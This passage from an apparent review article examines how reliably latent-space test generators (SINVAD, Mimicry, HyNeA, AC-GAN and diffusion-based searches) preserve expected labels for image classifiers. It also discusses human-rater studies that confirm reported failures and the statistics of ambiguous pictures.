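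The inherited label also affects how to interpret the search's success rates, which Kang and colleagues propose as a sign of which classes a classifier confuses. The search succeeded in more than 900 of 1,000 attempts in each direction between 4 and 9, but in fewer than 200 between 0 and 1. A classifier that agreed with people about every digit could produce the same pattern, because it is easy to turn a 4 into a 9 and hard to turn a 0 into a 1.

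Changes in the rate for a single pair are more informative. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some training labels and measured the success rate for the affected digits. When they mixed up at most 10% of the labels, the success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mixing than the test-set error rate did (0.88 versus 0.53 on average). The digits' shapes and the VAE stayed the same, so the rise in success rate should reflect a change in the classifier, even if many of the pictures were ambiguous.

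### Labels that come from the request

A conditional generator takes a class y along with the latent vector z and returns an image g(z, y), so it can produce a picture of a chosen class, which SINVAD's VAE can't do. The search changes only z, and the study uses y as the expected label. Kang and colleagues mention a test generator by Byun and colleagues that does this with a conditional VAE. They argue that such a generator has difficulty making pictures that confuse people. Their own aim was to make such pictures, but these are a drawback for a tester who needs a reliable label.

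*Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) introduced the AC-GAN, a conditional GAN. Its discriminator estimates whether a picture is real, and an auxiliary classifier within it estimates which class the picture shows. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real and that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched the latent space of an AC-GAN for pictures that a classifier would misread. To turn a requested class s into a prediction of class t, they minimised

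L = −log f(t | x) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | x)

where x = g(z, s) and m is the number of latent dimensions. The first term falls as the classifier under test, f, becomes more confident of the wrong class t. The second penalises any latent number that moves more than ε from its random starting value. The third rises if the auxiliary classifier, c, stops recognising the requested class. It acts as an automatic second opinion, on the assumption that the two classifiers make largely unrelated mistakes.

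In all their experiments on MNIST, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, which removes the third term, the auxiliary classifier's check on the label. That left only the class input and the short distance from a random start to keep the label correct. They used the third term for house numbers and for photographs of faces. *AT-GAN* (2019) objects that even a picture the auxiliary classifier labels correctly may not look realistic to people, so the method needs human raters.

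Song and colleagues had five raters label each picture, with an option for pictures that belonged to no class, and used the majority label. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 pictures of each digit for each of two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. Each classifier gave all of its pictures a label other than the requested digit, so the share that raters assigned to the requested digit is the share of confirmed failures.

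| Requested digit | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| All ten digits | 86.6% | 88.8% |

The overall figures are high, but for the digit 1 about half of the reported failures were false. A 1 is a single stroke, so a small addition may turn it into something else. Majority votes from the same kind of panel were correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits, so careless rating can't explain the result. But that test didn't include pictures from the generator before any search, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected 1s were already wrong when the search began.

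A majority vote also hides disagreement. All five raters chose the same label for only around half of the pictures. If only 60% of people would give a picture the requested label, a panel of five would still confirm it as a failure 68% of the time.

People can agree with the expected label much more often. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used StyleGAN to make 4,800 misleading pictures of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, and three people labelled each one. The majority gave the expected label for 99.2% of the pictures, with 99.7% for those that stayed close to the original and 98.7% for those with coarser changes. There may also be fewer convincing intermediates between kinds of scene than between handwritten digits.

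Dunn and colleagues combine a requested label with an inherited one. They use BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, to generate a picture of a requested class, such as "palace", and assume that the picture shows that class, or O(g(z, y)) = y. They then add a number to each output of the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which mostly affect large features, and assume that the altered picture still shows a palace.

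Their search also continues past the point where two classes tie, until the score of a chosen wrong class exceeds every other score by a set margin. This makes the misclassification more decisive, but the extra distance may take the picture further from what people would call a palace.

The 2021 study did not ask people to label the new pictures. It cites earlier experiments by the same group, in which people gave about 80% of altered pictures the same label as the seed. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough to reveal faults, and note that a stricter limit on the changes would raise the rate but require more computation. At 80%, one reported failure in five would be false. The rate could differ for classes that people may find hard to tell apart, such as palaces and castles.

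In part of the study by Dunn and colleagues, the exact label mattered less because they knew what was wrong with the classifiers. For example, they had trained one to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. They then checked by eye whether the search had changed the sky, and found that it had in 67% of the searches that began with a palace and 73% of those that began with a castle. For a classifier trained to tell mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, the figures were only 15% and 16%. If little but the sky has changed, a new prediction is suspicious even when people can't agree what the building is. A tester who doesn't already know the fault would find such patterns harder to recognise.

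### Asking in words

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned on each of their datasets, take the requested class from the prompt. At each step of noise removal, such a model usually estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the results:

estimate = e₀ + s · (e₁ − e₀)

Here e₀ is the estimate without the prompt, e₁ is the estimate with it, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the model uses e₁ unchanged. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence, so pictures match the words more closely but vary less and are sometimes worse in quality.

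Maryam and colleagues set the scale to 3.5 when they generated seeds and to 1.4 when they altered them. They write that this favours variety among the seeds and adherence to the label during the search, but by their own description of the parameter, these values should do the opposite. The prompt had a strong influence on the seeds and a weaker one during the search, when the label was at greater risk. The same noisy vector would normally decode to a somewhat different picture at each setting, so the change of setting, rather than the search, may have caused part of the difference between a seed and its altered versions. They chose the values after preliminary experiments, but raising the second one might preserve more labels.

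A prompt can also specify more than a class. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) start from written requirements, each with a precondition and a postcondition. For example, if a digit is a 3 and very thick, the network must label it as a 3. They pick out the training pictures that meet the precondition, fine-tune the text-to-image model Flux on them, and use the precondition as the prompt. They then draw latent vectors at random, without search, and check the classifier's answers against the postcondition.

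This approach depends on automatic labelling at two stages. To select training pictures, Mozumder and colleagues used existing software to measure the thickness, slant and height of digits, and a model that answers yes-or-no questions about photographs. To check whether the generated pictures met the preconditions, they trained further classifiers to detect the relevant features. Those classifiers can also make mistakes, possibly on the same pictures as the network under test.

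A requirement can be written so that some of these mistakes don't matter. Mozumder and colleagues accept any of ImageNet's 59 bird classes for a picture of an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, so the generator need not get the species right. A driving requirement forbids acceleration when a vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. The traffic rule it comes from requires a larger gap, so accelerating would still be wrong if the generator mistakenly placed the vehicle at 11 metres. The requirement about the thick 3 has no such leeway, because its postcondition allows only one digit.

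### Why a requested class is only a tendency

Training makes a conditional generator produce the requested class on average over random latent vectors, but doesn't guarantee the class for any particular vector. Even without a search, a very small error rate in the generator can account for many of the reported failures.

Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 1 of every 1,000 pictures. The classifier under test misclassifies 5 pictures in 1,000, and when the generator draws the wrong digit, the classifier nearly always identifies the digit actually drawn. Among a million random pictures, there will be about 5,000 genuine errors and about 1,000 wrong digits that the classifier identifies correctly. All 6,000 are reported as failures, so about one in six reported failures is false. If a better classifier misclassifies only 1 picture in 1,000, about half of the reported failures are false,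 even though the generator's error rate is the same.

A search makes the average even less relevant, because it looks for vectors on which the prediction and the request differ. The difference may come from a mistake by either the generator or the classifier. In Maryam and colleagues' study, the classifier's prediction matched the request for 99 of the 100 digits that a conditional GAN made before the search. After a search with the larger step size, raters saw the requested digit in only 63% of the pictures they considered valid.

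Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is nevertheless the likelier culprit. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. They model each as a linear function with random, independent weights no larger than K, and change every input by at most ε. With m inputs and n outputs, the largest average change per output is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

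4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

This comes to roughly 110εK for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 outputs, and about 1,600εK for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. If the same K and ε apply to both, the generator should be much more stable, so a disagreement would more often be the classifier's mistake.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and they do not prove the result for non-linear networks. A trained network's weights are not random or independent, and an upper limit on a change is not an estimate of its usual size. The bound is also on the average change per pixel, and closing the top of a 4 turns it into a 9 while barely changing that average. The raters' judgments of the 1s show that the argument can fail badly for a particular class.

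### Generators that avoid the boundary

The training of an AC-GAN gives testers another reason for confidence, at least in the seeds. Shu, Bui and Ermon, in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution* (2017), showed that the auxiliary classifier discourages the generator from making ambiguous pictures. Under certain assumptions, training amounts to imitating the real pictures as closely as possible while keeping

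average of H(p*(y | x)) ≤ ε

Here, p*(y | x) is the true probability of each label y for a generated picture x, and H is the entropy of these probabilities, which measures uncertainty. The entropy is zero for a picture with only one possible label and about 0.69 for a picture split evenly between two labels.

Shu and colleagues showed this effect with an artificial task. Class A contained 0s and 1s, and class B contained 0s and 2s, so a 0 could belong to either class. As they gave the auxiliary classifier more weight, the AC-GAN produced fewer 0s. On ordinary MNIST, it favoured plain 1s over 1s with serifs, which look more like 2s. Its digits scored slightly higher than real ones, 9.94 compared with 9.80, on the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can easily recognise the images.

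Later work found that the bias is hard to remove from this design. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) reports low variety on real datasets even when the auxiliary classifier has little weight. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) proves that even if a generator already matches the real pictures and labels perfectly, training still pushes it away from them, towards less variety within each class.

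This means that random pictures from an AC-GAN should have clearer labels than real handwriting, but that some valid forms will be rare or missing. A classifier that fails on 1s with serifs might pass a test built from such a generator. The limit on ambiguity also applies only to the average. If the average entropy is 0.01, one picture in 70 could still be evenly split between two digits. Random sampling would seldom return one of these pictures, but a search guided by the classifier's uncertainty may lead directly to them.

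### Where each kind of label goes wrong

An inherited label is nearly always right at the start, because a person assigned it to a real picture, but nothing in the generator keeps it correct as the search changes that picture. An inherited label should be least reliable when decoding is poor, the search moves far, or the classes are close together. A requested label can be wrong before the search begins, but the class input still influences every picture generated during the search. A requested label should be least reliable for classes and variants that the generator has learned badly, and when the setting that enforces the request is weak.

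| Study | Expected label | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Label of the encoded test picture | People rated resemblance to two classes |
| Song and colleagues | Requested class | Five raters labelled each picture |
| Dunn and colleagues | Requested class, inherited after changes | Earlier survey, about 80% preserved |
| Maryam and colleagues, VAE | Label of the encoded test picture | Two raters labelled each picture |
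| Maryam and colleagues, GAN and diffusion | Requested class | Two raters labelled each picture |
| Mozumder and colleagues | Class in the written requirement | Trained classifiers detected features |

Maryam and colleagues' raters found no consistent advantage for the conditional GAN over the VAE, although a class input might be expected to protect labels better than distance alone. The two are hard to compare directly because the VAEs started from far fewer usable seeds on the harder datasets and the generators differed in quality.

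To find out which step makes a label wrong, researchers would need people to label the pictures both before and after the search. If people already reject many pictures before the search, the decoder or the generator is the cause, and a shorter search will not help much. If they accept nearly all of those pictures but reject many of the final ones, the search itself is changing the class. Maryam and colleagues used the classifier under test to check the pictures before the search and people to check the final ones. This can't fully separate the two causes, because the classifier may accept a seed that people would not recognise.

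## How many reported failures survive human checking?

To confirm a reported failure, researchers show people the picture and check whether they give it the expected label. Three studies of latent-space search tools did this and published enough detail to show where failures are rejected. The share confirmed varies widely. Riccio and Tonella's raters confirmed all 20 failures that one tool found on photographs of pizza, but only about 6 of the 100 that another found on house numbers. In the much larger study by Maryam and colleagues, about a third of the reported failures were confirmed.

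Both teams recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Each survey included one picture with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. Two people labelled each picture.

### From 100 reported failures to 6

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools. Two of them, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, use generative models. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, changes the outputs of a generator's early layers. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change the pixels of an existing picture. DLFuzz adds faint noise, while DeepXplore alters the brightness or covers small patches. DeepJanus shifts the control points of a digit's strokes.

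The researchers collected 100 failures per tool on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet they collected 20 per tool, leaving out DeepJanus because it can't represent photographs. They set no limit on search time because they wanted to judge the pictures rather than the tools' speed. To save computation, they started every digit search from a picture of a 5 and every ImageNet search from a picture of a pizza. The surveys had 220 participants, and each survey mixed pictures from all the tools.

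Among the latent-space searches, SINVAD on house numbers lost the most reported failures to human checking. The two raters agreed on whether 74 of the 100 pictures were house numbers at all, and Riccio and Tonella left the other 26 out of their analysis. Of the 74, 67 were valid and 7 were not. Only 6 of the 67 valid pictures (9%) still showed a 5. The other 61 looked like house numbers but no longer counted as 5s. Even if all 26 disputed pictures had been clear 5s, at most 32 of the 100 reported failures would have survived.

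Each published percentage has a different base. SINVAD's validity rate of 90% on SVHN is a share of the 74 pictures on which the raters agreed, and its label preservation rate of 9% is a share of the 67 valid ones. The last column of the table uses these percentages to calculate the number of confirmed failures.

| Dataset and tool | Reported failures | Raters agreed on validity | Valid, of those agreed | Seed's class, of those valid | Confirmed failures |
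|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SINVAD | 100 | 96% | 100% | 58% | 56 |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 100 | 94% | 99% | 54% | 50 |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 100 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 98 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 100 | 74% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100 | 73% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 20 | 50% | 60% | 83% | 5 |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |
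| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 20 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19 |

On MNIST, raters recognised nearly every picture as a digit, but only about half of the pictures from the two generative tools were still 5s. Careless rating can't explain this, because 98 of the 100 DLFuzz pictures in the same surveys were still 5s. The search must therefore have changed many of the digits.

The house numbers are harder to interpret. DLFuzz's noise is meant to be almost invisible, so it should not turn a 5 into a 1, yet raters saw a 5 in only half of its valid pictures. Riccio and Tonella point out that the noise can build up over many steps, but also that SVHN pictures are complex, low-resolution scenes, which people may find hard to read. Many also include parts of neighbouring digits, and a rater might name one of those. Raters would therefore probably have missed the 5 in some of these pictures even before the search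 changed them.

On house numbers, 46% of the valid pictures from Feature Perturbations kept their label, close to the 50% for DLFuzz, which serves here as a rough control. Only 9% of SINVAD's did. DeepJanus also kept only 9% (4 of 46), and it doesn't search a latent space, so heavy losses on house numbers are not limited to latent-space search. DeepJanus draws its digits in black and white strokes, so they look nothing like the photographs in the dataset.

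On ImageNet, most of SINVAD's failures were lost earlier, at the validity check, because people couldn't clearly recognise any object in the pictures. Riccio and Tonella had replaced SINVAD's VAE with BigGAN, the large generator that Feature Perturbations also uses. The raters agreed on the validity of only 10 of the 20 pictures and accepted 6 as valid, of which 5 still showed a pizza. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

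The perfect score for Feature Perturbations is based on only 20 pictures, all of pizza. A tool whose failures survive human checking 86% of the time would still score 20 out of 20 in about one test in 20. The answer options may also have raised the score. Raters could choose between pizza and the class the classifier had predicted, or answer "Another real-world object" or "No real-world objects", so someone who saw something vaguely like a pizza had only one other named class to consider.

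Results for a single digit are equally hard to generalise, because Song and colleagues' results differed sharply between digits even with the same generator and classifier. We can't tell from Riccio and Tonella's data whether the 5 is easier or harder to preserve than the average digit.

The two automatic validators in the study accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new validator on the judgements of the study's human raters.

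### A third of 1,819 failures

Maryam and colleagues covered more classes and generators. They ran the genetic search described earlier with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. They used 100 starting pictures for each of the 15 combinations of generator and task. The classifiers under test recognised 1,108 of the 1,500 pictures, and the researchers searched twice from each recognised picture, once with a smaller starting step and once with a larger one.

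Raters answered the same kind of question as in Riccio and Tonella's study. For ImageNet, the options were the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, another object, or no object. The researchers needed 182 surveys and 364 people to cover all the reported failures.

The paper gives results for each combination but no overall count. The counts in its results table add up to 2,216 searches and 1,819 reported failures. Both raters judged 1,177 of these pictures valid, and 634 of those, or 35% of the reported failures, also kept the expected label.

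| Task | Searches | Reported failures | Judged valid | Confirmed failures | Confirmed, of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 570 | 338 | 203 | 103 | 30% |
| SVHN | 490 | 379 | 132 | 54 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 390 | 351 | 173 | 84 | 24% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 372 | 371 | 320 | 149 | 40% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 394 | 380 | 349 | 244 | 64% |
| All tasks | 2,216 | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 | 35% |

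The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without the pizzas it would be 27%, and without either ImageNet class it would be 23%. The 1,819 pictures are also not independent, because two searches began from each seed. A different collection of tasks and tools could easily give 20% or 50%.

The number of reported failures says even less about the classifiers. With the larger starting step, 1,104 of 1,108 searches ended in a reported failure, although the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75% on ImageNet to 99.5% on MNIST. A tester who counted only changed predictions would conclude that all of them fail almost everywhere. (The step size had no consistent effect on how many pictures kept their label.)

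Human checking rejected failures for different reasons in different tasks. On SVHN, fewer than two raters considered 247 pictures valid, and another 78 were valid but had lost the expected label. For the teddy bears, only 51 pictures failed the validity check, but 171 valid ones had lost the label. A tool can produce recognisable objects nearly every time and still have most of its reported failures rejected.

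These validity figures are lower than Riccio and Tonella's partly because the two studies count differently. Maryam and colleagues divide the valid pictures by all reported failures, so a picture on which the raters disagreed lowers the figure, whereas Riccio and Tonella remove such pictures before dividing. Under Maryam and colleagues' rule, SINVAD's validity on SVHN would have been 67% rather than 90%. The share of all reported failures that survive is a fairer comparison. By that measure, both studies' VAE-based searches did badly on house numbers, with 6 of 100 failures surviving for SINVAD and 15 of 99 for Maryam and colleagues' search.

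### No generator is best everywhere

This table splits the same counts by generator. Each cell gives the number of confirmed failures out of those reported, with both step sizes combined.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 104 (45%) | 18 of 131 (14%) |
| SVHN | 15 of 99 (15%) | 20 of 119 (17%) | 19 of 161 (12%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 71 (13%) | 9 of 115 (8%) | 66 of 165 (40%) |
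| ImageNet, teddy bear | 18 of 28 (64%) | 46 of 170 (27%) | 85 of 173 (49%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 36 of 50 (72%) | 80 of 186 (43%) | 128 of 144 (89%) |
| All tasks | 116 of 351 (33%) | 202 of 694 (29%) | 316 of 774 (41%) |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas and worst on both digit datasets. Maryam and colleagues suggest that simple, low-resolution pictures have too little detail for a diffusion model to use. The model was originally trained on colour pictures, so it also had to adapt to greyscale for MNIST.

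In the bottom row, the VAE's survival rate is clearly lower than the diffusion model's, mostly because of the mix of tasks. The VAE had few usable seeds on ImageNet, where survival was high, so its total consists mostly of digits and house numbers. If each of the five tasks counts equally, the survival rate is 40% for the VAE, 41% for the diffusion model and 28% for the GAN.

The VAE's high rates on ImageNet need some caution too. Its teddy bear result comes from only 14 seeds, the ones the classifier could still recognise after the VAE blurred them. These may have been unusually plain pictures that are hard to mistake for anything else. A tester who needs many confirmed failures would still prefer the diffusion model for photographs, because it produced 85 confirmed failures from 100 starting pictures of teddy bears, while the VAE produced 18.

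Diffusion has a large advantage on CIFAR-10, but a smaller one than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, with the larger step the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN. The results table lists 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, a ratio of about seven.

### When people can tick several classes

The surveys described so far make raters pick one class, even if they see both a 5 and a 6 in a picture. Weißl and colleagues let people tick every class they recognised, or "Not applicable" if they saw none. They tested Mimicry, their tool that blends a seed with an example of a target class, alongside SINVAD and DeepJanus on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and ten animal classes from ImageNet.

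The researchers drew ten pictures at random for each tool and dataset and recruited 30 people per dataset, about 20 of whom passed the attention check. The table gives the share of judgements in which people recognised the seed's class, the target class or any class.

| Dataset | Mimicry: seed's class | Mimicry: target class | Mimicry: any class | SINVAD: seed's class | SINVAD: any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
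| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% | 36.0% | 79.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% | 27.2% | 75.7% |
| SVHN | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 13.4% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% | 24.3% | 70.7% |

The first column is not a rate of confirmed failures, because Mimicry searches for ties between two classes and the classifier still labels some of its pictures correctly. A low figure is not necessarily a defect either. If people drew the boundary exactly where the classifier does, a perfect result would look to them equally like the target class and the seed's class. Mimicry's digits come close to this on average, with 46% and 42%.

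That average could arise because each picture divides people, or because half of the pictures are clear examples of the seed's class and the other half are clear examples of the target class. The balance was very different for DeepJanus on MNIST, where people saw the seed's digit in 69% of the judgements and the target in only 9%.

On photographs, Mimicry often produced something other than a mixture of its two intended classes. The sum of its first two columns is the largest possible share of judgements that named either intended class, and the rest of the valid judgements must have named only other classes. This remainder is about 8% on MNIST but at least 46% on ImageNet, where people saw an unrelated animal more often than either of the two Mimicry had blended.

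The choice of classes probably contributed to this. The ten ImageNet classes include three kinds of shark, two kinds of ray, and both cocks and hens. If a participant mistakes a tiger shark for a great white, the image counts as having lost its label, although it may be clear to a biologist. Weißl and colleagues showed participants examples of each class beforehand, but this may not have been enough to teach them the difference.

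About 20 people judged each picture, far more than in the other two studies. But each percentage for a tool and dataset comes from only ten pictures, so a single picture can change it by ten points. SINVAD's lead over Mimicry on ImageNet, 24% compared with 19%, is therefore equivalent to about half a picture. Weißl and colleagues think SINVAD did comparatively well there because it mostly blurs an existing photograph, and people can often still recognise a blurred animal.

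### A newer test with a yes-or-no question

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool called HyNeA and compared it with Mimicry and with Maryam and colleagues' diffusion-based search. HyNeA adds a small trainable network to a fixed diffusion model. For each picture, it adjusts the added network's weights until the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class, while penalising changes to the pixels. This requires access to the classifier's internals. HyNeA is closely related to latent-space search but is not an example of it, because it changes weights rather than a latent vector.

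Raters saw a picture and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether it contained an object of the expected class. The study used ten ImageNet classes, including pizza and teddy bear, and 20 people gave usable answers.

| Tool | Pictures judged | Expected class present | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 78.7% | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 28.7% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion-based search | 4 | 46.3% | 7.5% |

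To make the comparison fair, the researchers replaced Mimicry's usual search for a tie with HyNeA's objectives, which reward a confident wrong answer and closeness to the original picture. Mimicry's pictures still lost the expected class most of the time, so that search can't explain these losses. Rewarding a confident wrong answer may push a blended picture even further towards the target class than searching for a tie would.

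The result for the diffusion-based search is much weaker evidence, because it rests on only four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. In Maryam and colleagues' own study, 213 of the 317 failures reported for these two classes (67%) survived human checking. A single picture can change the four-picture result by up to 25 percentage points, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

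HyNeA's pictures also changed less. Their structural similarity to the originals was between 0.74 and 0.78, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.2 for Mimicry and between 0.35 and 0.57 for the diffusion-based search. DLFuzz kept nearly all its labels on MNIST largely because its pictures also stayed close to the originals. A tester who wants pictures that differ substantially from existing ones can't expect as many labels to survive.

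A label is also easier to confirm in a yes-or-no question than in a choice among classes, because someone who sees a shape halfway between a ray and a shark can truthfully say yes when asked about either. Agreement among the raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

Other large surveys do not give a survival rate. Kang and colleagues collected 18,000 judgements of how much a picture resembled each of two classes. For *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), 69 people answered 1,069 questions, some of which asked them to relabel pictures near a decision boundary. The study's tool changes one feature of a picture at a time. If the feature matters to the task, such as glasses in a test for glasses, the tool drops the old label and gets a new one from a vision-language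 model. The researchers used people's answers to check that model, not to count how many failures were real.

### House numbers do worse than handwritten digits

For every latent-space tool that researchers tried on both MNIST and SVHN, people saw the expected class in a smaller share of all pictures on SVHN. This holds for SINVAD and Feature Perturbations in Riccio and Tonella's study, all three generators in Maryam and colleagues' study, and Mimicry and SINVAD in Weißl and colleagues' study. The difference is slight for the diffusion model, at 12% on SVHN and 14% on MNIST, and if we count only valid pictures, it kept the label more often on SVHN. The pattern is more convincing because the three teams used different classifiers, seeds and questions.

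However, the pattern also holds for DLFuzz, DeepXplore and DeepJanus, which don't search a latent space, so it may have more to do with the pictures than with the search. To find out, the researchers would have had to include unaltered house numbers in the same surveys and report how often people named them correctly. If people name only 70% of the unaltered pictures correctly, they can't be expected to do much better on pictures from any test generator.

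Photographs show no comparable pattern. In Maryam and colleagues' study, survival on ImageNet was 64% for pizzas and 40% for teddy bears, while people saw the seed's class in only 19% of judgements of Mimicry's animal images. Few of the classes that raters could choose from closely resemble a pizza, but at least two closely resemble a tiger shark, so a single survival rate for ImageNet would mean little without the list of classes.

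The results also don't settle whether better classifiers lead to fewer confirmed failures, as Riccio and Tonella's earlier experiment with two MNIST classifiers suggested. In Maryam and colleagues' study, ImageNet had the least accurate classifier and the highest survival rate, which fits that pattern. But MNIST had the most accurate classifier and a higher survival rate than SVHN and CIFAR-10. Image size, generator quality and the survey options also differed between datasets, so any of them could explain the differences in survival rate.

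Low survival rates are common in latent-space search but not inevitable. Song and colleagues' study and *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* report much higher rates. Methods may explain part of the difference. Unlike Song and colleagues, Maryam and colleagues did not penalise large moves in latent space, and they left out pictures on which their two raters disagreed about validity.

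The studies are not fully independent. Vincenzo Riccio is an author of all three main studies and of the HyNeA paper, and they share much of their survey design. Researchers also tend to report good results for their own tools. For example, Mimicry mostly beat SINVAD in the paper that introduced Mimicry, and HyNeA beat Mimicry in the HyNeA paper.

Some unconfirmed failures may still be classifier errors, because the classifier's answer can differ from both the expected label and the raters' new one. In Maryam and colleagues' study, 543 pictures were valid but no longer had the expected label. The classifier may have been right about most of them, because the search pushes a picture towards the class that the classifier then predicts. Neither Maryam and colleagues nor Riccio and Tonella report how often the raters' new label matched the classifier's answer, though they could work this out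 from the answers they already have.

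## How many of the reported failures are ambiguous?

No survey of latent-space search has published the share of reported failures that are ambiguous, and the published totals are consistent with almost any share. To find out whether people disagree about a picture's label, researchers need many independent labels for each picture and separate results for each one. Riccio and Tonella collected two labels per picture, as did Maryam and colleagues. Weißl and colleagues collected about 20 per picture but published only averages.

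### What small panels can reveal

Suppose half of all people would give a picture the expected label and the other half would choose one other class. Two people picked at random will both give the expected label 25% of the time, both choose the other class 25% of the time, and disagree 50% of the time. These percentages are the same whether each person is equally likely to give either label or half are sure of one label and half are sure of the other.

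A study that keeps only the pictures on which both raters name the same class will drop half of these evenly split pictures. It will count a quarter as confirmed failures and another quarter as label changes, without marking either group as ambiguous. The table gives the same calculation for other splits and for panels of five.

| People who would give the expected label | Rule | Result: expected class | Result: other class | No result |
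|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Two raters must match | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | Five raters must match | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 50% | Majority of five | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | Two raters must match | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 60% | Five raters must match | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| 60% | Majority of five | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% | Two raters must match | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 80% | Five raters must match | 33% | Under 1% | 67% |
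| 80% | Majority of five | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Requiring five matching labels removes nearly all the pictures that split raters evenly, but it also removes some clear ones. If each rater clicks on the wrong option 3% of the time, all five will label a perfectly clear picture correctly only 86% of the time. A majority vote of five raters between two classes always returns a label, and that label doesn't show whether the picture was ambiguous.

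Song and colleagues' panels of five show how hard such votes are to interpret. All five raters agreed on only about half of the pictures. We would expect this if 53% of the pictures were evenly split and the rest were clear, but also if every picture were clear and each rater clicked on a random wrong digit 13% of the time. With ties broken at random, a majority vote among such careless raters would still be right for about 99.6% of clear digits, which is the accuracy Song and colleagues measured on real digits. So the accuracy of majority votes on real digits doesn't show that the disagreement about generated digits comes from the pictures rather than from careless raters.

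### Agreement on a digit, or only that it is a digit?

Riccio and Tonella discarded the pictures on which their two raters disagreed. As their rule is worded, though, if one rater calls a picture a 5 and the other calls it a 6, they still agree that it is valid, so it would not be discarded.

The raters agreed on 96 of SINVAD's 100 MNIST pictures, but they did not have to name the same digit to agree. If they had, the study would nearly answer the question for this tool, because at most four pictures could have received two different digits. A picture that half of people read as one digit and half as another would receive two different digits half the time, so four disagreements would suggest about eight such pictures among the 100, and more than 15 would be unlikely.

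The wording suggests that the raters had to agree only that a picture showed a digit, not which digit it was. Kang and colleagues' survey fits this reading better, since about 30 people looked at each picture and found SINVAD's digits more confusing than real ones. If so, only one rater took each of the four discarded pictures for a digit, and any number of the other 96 may have received two different digits.

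Riccio and Tonella do not say how they treated pictures that the two raters labelled as different digits when they calculated label preservation. They probably kept these pictures in the total, because all 14 of their percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of all the valid ones. For example, 79% of DeepXplore's 52 valid house numbers is 41. The simplest rule would be that a picture keeps its label only if both raters name the seed's class. Under that rule, if each rater has a 50% chance of naming the seed's class, the picture has a 25% chance of becoming a confirmed failure and a 75% chance of counting as a label change.

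Maryam and colleagues defined agreement in the same way. Under the same rule for label preservation, three very different sets of pictures would each produce the study's totals of 1,177 valid pictures and 634 confirmed failures. We again call a picture ambiguous if at least a fifth of people choose the less popular label.

| What the 1,177 valid pictures might be | Ambiguous share | Pictures with two different labels |
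|---|---|---|
| 634 clear pictures of the expected class and 543 clear pictures of other classes | 0% | 0 |
| 453 clear pictures of the expected class and 724 evenly split pictures | 62% | About 362 |
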